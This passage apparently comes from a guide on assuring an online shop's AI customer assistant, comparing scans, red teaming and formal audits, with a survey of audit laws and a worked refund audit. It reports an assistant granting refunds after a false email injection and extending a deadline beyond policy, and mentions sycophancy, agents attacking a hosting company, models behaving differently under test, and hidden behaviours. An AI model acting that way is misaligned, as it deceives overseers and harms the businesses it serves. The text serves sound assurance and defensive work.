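| Typical misses | Faults that nobody has listed, and attackers who adapt | Rare failures that take thousands of attempts to appear, subjects the team doesn't know, and changes made after it leaves |

The shop should scan the assistant first and fix what it can, so that the red team doesn't spend expensive days rediscovering the false email. It should bring in a red team before launch, and again whenever the assistant gains a significant new power, such as changing delivery addresses. Between red team exercises, it can run the scan after every change to the system.

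The four red teamers could be a fraud investigator, a customer service employee, someone who has attacked language models before, and a fluent speaker of another language that many customers use. Two could see the scan results from the start, while the other two work without them for the first few days. This would save some time without steering everyone towards the same faults. When someone finds a promising attack, an agent could try hundreds of variations overnight, and the team could read the most serious results in the morning.

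Suppose the customer service employee mentions a bereavement and the assistant extends her returns deadline by a month. The team repeats the conversation ten times, and the assistant extends the deadline in seven. Before writing a probe, the shop has to decide whether this is a fault. The written policy allows no extension, but the managers may want to make an exception for bereaved customers. If they do, they should change the policy and tell the assistant how long the extension can be. The new probe can then check that bereaved customers get the extension and that the assistant doesn't offer it to anyone else.

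## Comparing a scan with an audit

Suppose the company that processes the shop's card payments wants proof that the AI assistant doesn't issue unauthorised refunds. The shop could send its latest scan report, but the payment company may ask for an audit because it can't check from the report how the shop chose the probes, built the test copy or decided which results to include.

### What makes an assessment an audit

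A scan supplies only part of what an audit requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

| What an audit needs | At the shop | What the shop's own scan contributes |
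|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | A written rule for which refunds the assistant may issue | A success rule for each probe, which may be narrower than the returns policy |
| Independence | An auditor who didn't build the assistant and whose fee doesn't depend on the result | Nothing |
| Sufficient access | The live configuration, payment records, change history and staff | Prompts, replies and payments from a test copy |
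| Evidence that others can check | Records complete enough for a second auditor to reach the same conclusion | Saved prompts and verdicts that someone can rerun |
| A conclusion someone answers for | An opinion signed by a named auditor | A success rate |

Auditors can be more or less independent of the companies they audit. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on state senator Jerry McNerney's website. Readers need to know this to judge METR's findings, though it doesn't show that the findings were biased. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such relationships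 and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited.

An audit can also miss a threat because its criteria don't cover it. Many businesses already undergo audits against SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two widely used security standards. Jannawar (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, points out that neither has a control for prompt injection, though both cover access management and record-keeping. A SOC 2 report might therefore help the payment company learn who can change the shop's refund software, but not whether a false email can obtain a refund. A scan could test the false email, but would generally not show who can change the software.

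### Governance, model and application audits

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines how an organisation makes decisions about its models. A model audit tests the model, and an application audit tests a product built on it.

| Layer | Example | What a scan can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
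| Governance | Can someone delay a release after a failed test? | That a test ran on a certain date | Who read the result and what they did about it |
| Model | Does the rented model obey instructions in a quoted email? | How often it fails on the listed probes | The training data, and faults that nobody has listed |
| Application | Can a stranger's email obtain an improper refund? | How often an attack on the test copy leads to a payment | Whether the live assistant has the same configuration |

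The governance layer matters because a good test is useless if nobody acts on the result. For example, before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, a governance audit could have checked whether anyone at OpenAI had the authority and the evidence to stop the launch.

Mökander and colleagues argue that the layers provide effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them. If a model audit finds that the model often trusts quoted messages, the application auditor should test the shop's inbox thoroughly. Mökander and colleagues also suggest that companies building on someone else's model, such as the shop, could undergo governance audits.

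An audit can be right about what it examined and still be wrong about the organisation's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens at companies that develop models. All four have equivalents at the shop:

- The auditor tests the customer assistant but not a staff version that can issue larger refunds.
- Someone loosens a filter the day after the audit.
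- The email reader and the refund tool each pass separately, but are dangerous together.
- The chat window is well protected, while the password for the payment service is in a shared document.

A scan is especially prone to these errors because it usually tests one target in one configuration.

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors learn too little from black-box access. The results may not generalise beyond the inputs tried, and the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter produced a safe reply. With white-box access, an auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search for attacks more efficiently. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training conceals. Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box"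 access, which covers code, documentation, details of the training data and the developer's own test results.

Some evidence on planted behaviour supports the case for access to a model's weights, since Microsoft's backdoor scanner doesn't work through an API. But white-box tools did little to help AuditBench's investigator find hidden behaviours, so access to the weights may be of limited use without good tools for examining them.

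*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. The paper's claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a model may detect the test and behave differently, or the provider may serve customers another version. Otherwise the two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

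Developers have reasons to resist deeper access. An auditor could leak the weights, and a competitor could learn trade secrets from an auditor who works for several companies. Privacy law and export controls may also restrict what a developer can share. Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections that other industries already use:

- auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored devices
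- different auditors see different parts of the system
- contracts and professional penalties discourage leaks

These arrangements should also protect the auditor's work, because a developer that can see the test questions can train the model to answer them. The software framework PySyft is meant to protect both sides. Anthropic and AISI have tested it, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use, so it's unclear how well it would work for a full audit of a leading model.

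The shop's auditor has an easier task in some respects. The shop can provide its prompt, code and records without anyone's permission, but it can't provide the weights of its rented model. For a claim about refunds, the records are probably more useful than the weights would be.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable models. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

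| Level | Typical access and work | What the auditor still can't verify | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access to several versions with filters on and off, some internal information and interviews | Whether practice matches the documents; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, incident records and wider interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
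| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Compromised monitoring, collusion between several parties, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

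They describe the costs as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier models, defined as those no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment.

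The wording of an audit's conclusion should reflect the audit's assurance level. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of API testing found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could report reproducing the company's tests and confirming that it followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may benefit from greater demand for audits.

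A scan could take over some of the monitoring between audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and automatically monitoring anything that changes quickly, such as a model's behaviour over its API. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. At the shop, a finding about the assistant's powers should lapse if the assistant becomes able to change delivery addresses.

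The framework leaves out companies that only deploy models. Brundage and colleagues claim that an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. This seems too strong for claims that ordinary code can enforce. If the refund function rejects every improper request, the shop's auditor can verify that without knowing how the model was trained. The claim that the assistant never gives customers false advice depends much more on the model.

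### Whom the laws bind

Legislators have started to require testing and audits, but most of the duties fall on the largest model developers or on auditors.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing, with records, plus other risk management | Since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
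| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | An annual independent audit | From January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A state agency, and auditors that seek its approval | Criteria for approving auditors | By January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit | Registration, independence and a signed report | From January 2029 |

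The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 doesn't require the testers to be independent of the provider, so a provider could meet the testing duty with its own scans and red teams. As an outside check, the Commission can demand documents, ask for access to the API or source code, and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

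Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The lead auditor signs a report on the developer's compliance and internal controls, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Some violations can bring civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

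These rules include most of what an audit needs, but they let the company set many of the criteria. The Act lists subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover, and the developer decides how to address them. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer could pass with a weak framework that it follows carefully. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a developer could pass even if its model treated every false email about a refund as true.

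California's laws mostly regulate the auditors. SB 813 expressly doesn't require AI developers or deployers to undergo an audit, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). McNerney, who wrote the bill, also calls its framework voluntary in the press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Companies may still have a reason to take part, because an audit against one of the law's standards can count as relevant evidence if someone sues them over harm, though it doesn't settle the case. The other law, AB 1405, bars unregistered people from selling or conducting covered audits and lets the public report misconduct by registered auditors, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

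Congress might change what states can require of AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would originally have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on them. On 19 November, one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By 29 November, nobody had released the full revised text. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and it would leave rules for deployers in place. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that also calls for external audits, but CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* describes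 it as voluntary and non-binding.

None of these measures requires the shop to audit its assistant, because the shop only deploys a model that someone else trained. It still has to comply with consumer and data-protection law, and the payment company could require an audit in its contract.

### How New York City's audit duty failed

New York City requires some companies that use AI to have it audited. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. Before using such a tool, they need an independent bias audit of it from the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

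The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. But the law sets no pass mark, so the employer can publish this result and keep using the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

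Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied heavily on complaints, but the city's hotline misdirected three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls. Job applicants may also not know that a tool rejected them, so they would have little reason to complain.

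Illinois avoids some of these problems. Its thresholds are based on computing power and revenue, which are harder to dispute than whether a tool substantially assists a decision. Few companies will meet both thresholds, so regulators can more easily notice a missing report. But neither law guarantees that an audited system is safe, because New York sets no maximum level of bias and Illinois lets developers write much of their own standard.

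### From a scan result to audit evidence

The payment company wants assurance that the shop's assistant does not issue unauthorised refunds. The auditor first has to make this claim precise. In this invented audit, a refund is authorised if it meets the written returns policy or an employee approved it beforehand, and the claim covers every refund the live assistant issued between July and September.

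The shop's best evidence is its retest of the false email, in which the refund function paid none of the 11 refunds the assistant requested. But all 11 requests were for orders too old to return, so the retest would have had the same result even if the assistant was paying goodwill refunds on newer orders.

The auditor can fill part of this gap without using the model, by sending requests straight to the refund function on the test copy, including partial refunds, duplicate refunds and orders one day past the deadline. They could also rerun some of the shop's probes and add some the shop hasn't seen. Before relying on the results, they should confirm that the prompt, tools and refund code on the test copy match those of the live assistant.

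Even then, the tests would show only what the assistant does under test conditions. The auditor still needs evidence of what happened during the three months.

| What is missing | What the auditor asks for | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every refund from the payment company's records, compared with the shop's records of orders, returns and approvals | Improper refunds, or refunds missing from the shop's own log |
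| Change records | The dates of all changes to the model, prompt, tools and refund function, with the scans that followed | Periods when customers used a version that nobody had tested |
| Access controls | A list of who can edit the prompt, turn off checks or use the assistant's payment account | A way to issue refunds without going through the checks |
| Responsibility for repair | The name of the person who must fix each fault, the deadline and the retest results | Known faults that nobody fixed |

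The payment records matter because someone who can issue an improper refund might also be able to delete its entry from the shop's log. The records also let the auditor examine every refund instead of estimating a rate from a sample.

Suppose the records show 1,840 refunds. Of these, 1,812 match a valid return and another 24 have an employee's approval. The auditor reads some of those approvals and interviews the employees, in case they were approving everything without checking. The other four have neither a return nor an approval.

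All four date from one afternoon in August. The change records show that a developer switched off the refund check to fix a fault, then switched it back on that evening. The weekly scan missed the problem because it ran on the test copy, where the check was always on. The access controls let the developer switch off the check without anyone else's agreement, and no one was responsible for reviewing the refunds issued while it was off.

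The shop's claim is therefore false as stated. The auditor can sign a narrower conclusion, that 1,836 of the 1,840 refunds were authorised and the other four occurred while the check was off. The shop could require a second person's approval to switch off the check, make the function refuse all refunds while the check is off, and put a named manager in charge of both changes. The auditor would need to return to confirm that the shop had done all this and that it worked.
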